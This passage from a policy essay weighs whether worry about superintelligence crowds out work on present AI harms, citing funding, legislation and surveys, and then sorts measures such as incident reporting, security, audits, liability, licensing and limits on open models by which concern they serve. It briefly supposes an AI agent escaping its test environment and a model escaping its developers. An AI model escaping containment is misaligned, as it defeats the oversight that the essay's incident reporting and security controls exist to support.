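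Evidence on funders is thinner. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million for work on existential risk from AI. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised over $200 million for work on AI's current harms. The Ford Foundation had just given the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. So organisations working on present harms were still raising money after the extinction warnings of 2023. Their share of AI philanthropy may have fallen, but that would be crowding out only if the donors who gave to prevent extinction would otherwise have given to them.

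Policymakers have mostly dealt with both kinds of risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047. Of the six Senate hearings that Leach studied, one was about journalism and another about election deepfakes. At the 2025 Paris summit, policymakers shifted their focus away from existential risk. Brookings welcomed the change but didn't show that policymakers used the freed time to address present harms.

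Supporters of the argument could strengthen it by naming a bill on surveillance or discrimination that legislators set aside for one on superintelligence. Autumn 2026 is the best period to search, because the president and six companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" three weeks after Coxon resigned.

Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) suggests that talk of superintelligence could also do harm by exaggerating what AI can do. It argues that such exaggeration has encouraged the use of AI in war and health care before it is reliable enough. A doctor who thinks a program is almost superintelligent may be slower to question a wrong diagnosis. This could happen even if present harms got as much attention as ever, and the headline experiments didn't test for it.

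### The reverse charge

People who fear superintelligence sometimes complain that concern about present harms delays preparation for larger ones. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) says that existing rules address issues such as privacy, consumer safety and discrimination piecemeal, and don't treat AI as an existential threat. That is a gap in the law, but work on privacy didn't necessarily cause it. Lobbying, doubt about the danger and fear of losing a technological race could also explain it.

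Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is the closest thing to a documented case, because he cited other risks as a reason to reject a law on catastrophic ones. He objected that the bill concentrated on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that could be just as disruptive. But he also said the bill could burden California's companies and slow innovation, and that may have been reason enough for him.

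Concern about present harms may even help people who want action on superintelligence. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose more when the messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health. The researchers work for advocacy and policy groups, so they have a professional interest in what persuades people. Their results suggest that campaigners against superintelligence would benefit from also talking about unemployment.

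The reverse charge therefore has even less evidence than the original. Competition between the two concerns is possible, but neither side has shown that it has had a large effect.

### Measures that serve both concerns, and measures that don't

The usual reply to the distraction argument is that several problems can be serious at once. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that nobody should ignore the other issues. This is true, but it doesn't help a legislator who has time for only one AI bill this year. It is more useful to find measures that reduce both present harms and the risk from superintelligence.

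Incident reporting could help address both present harms and the risks of superintelligence. The same office could receive a report that a benefits system has wrongly cut off 500 families and a report that an AI agent has escaped from its test environment. In either case, other organisations could check whether their own systems had the same fault.

Better security also serves both purposes. Controls that keep intruders from reading users' medical questions can make a powerful model harder to steal, and some would make it harder for a model to escape.

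Outside audits for present harms and for loss of control overlap less. An auditor looking for discrimination in hiring needs records of who applied and who got the job, while one looking for loss of control needs access to unreleased models and logs of what agents did. A law that requires "audits" without saying which kind could easily produce only one.

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent any harm it would have to pay for, such as a wrongful arrest or a break-in at another firm. Liability works less well as the harm grows, because a company can't pay out more than it owns, and no lawsuit could follow human extinction.

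Other measures help with one concern but worsen the other. Suppose a licence to train AI costs $5 million a year in paperwork and testing. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05% of it on the licence, while a company with $10 million would spend half. Licensing might slow a dangerous race, but it would also protect the largest companies from competition, and concentrated power is one of the present harms that critics worry about most.

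Limits on open models involve a similar conflict. They make sense if the aim is to prevent an AI from spreading beyond anyone's control, but Richards and colleagues warn that they could hinder efforts to prevent monopolies and to make AI more transparent. Researchers can examine an open model for bias without asking its developer's permission.

Legislators can reduce these conflicts by regulating frontier training according to a model's size and abilities, and regulating hiring, policing and benefits software according to its use. A small company that sells hiring software would then need no licence to train a model, but it would still have to show that its product didn't discriminate. This would also answer Newsom's objection about smaller models. It would probably take two laws, though, so legislators' limited time would become a constraint.
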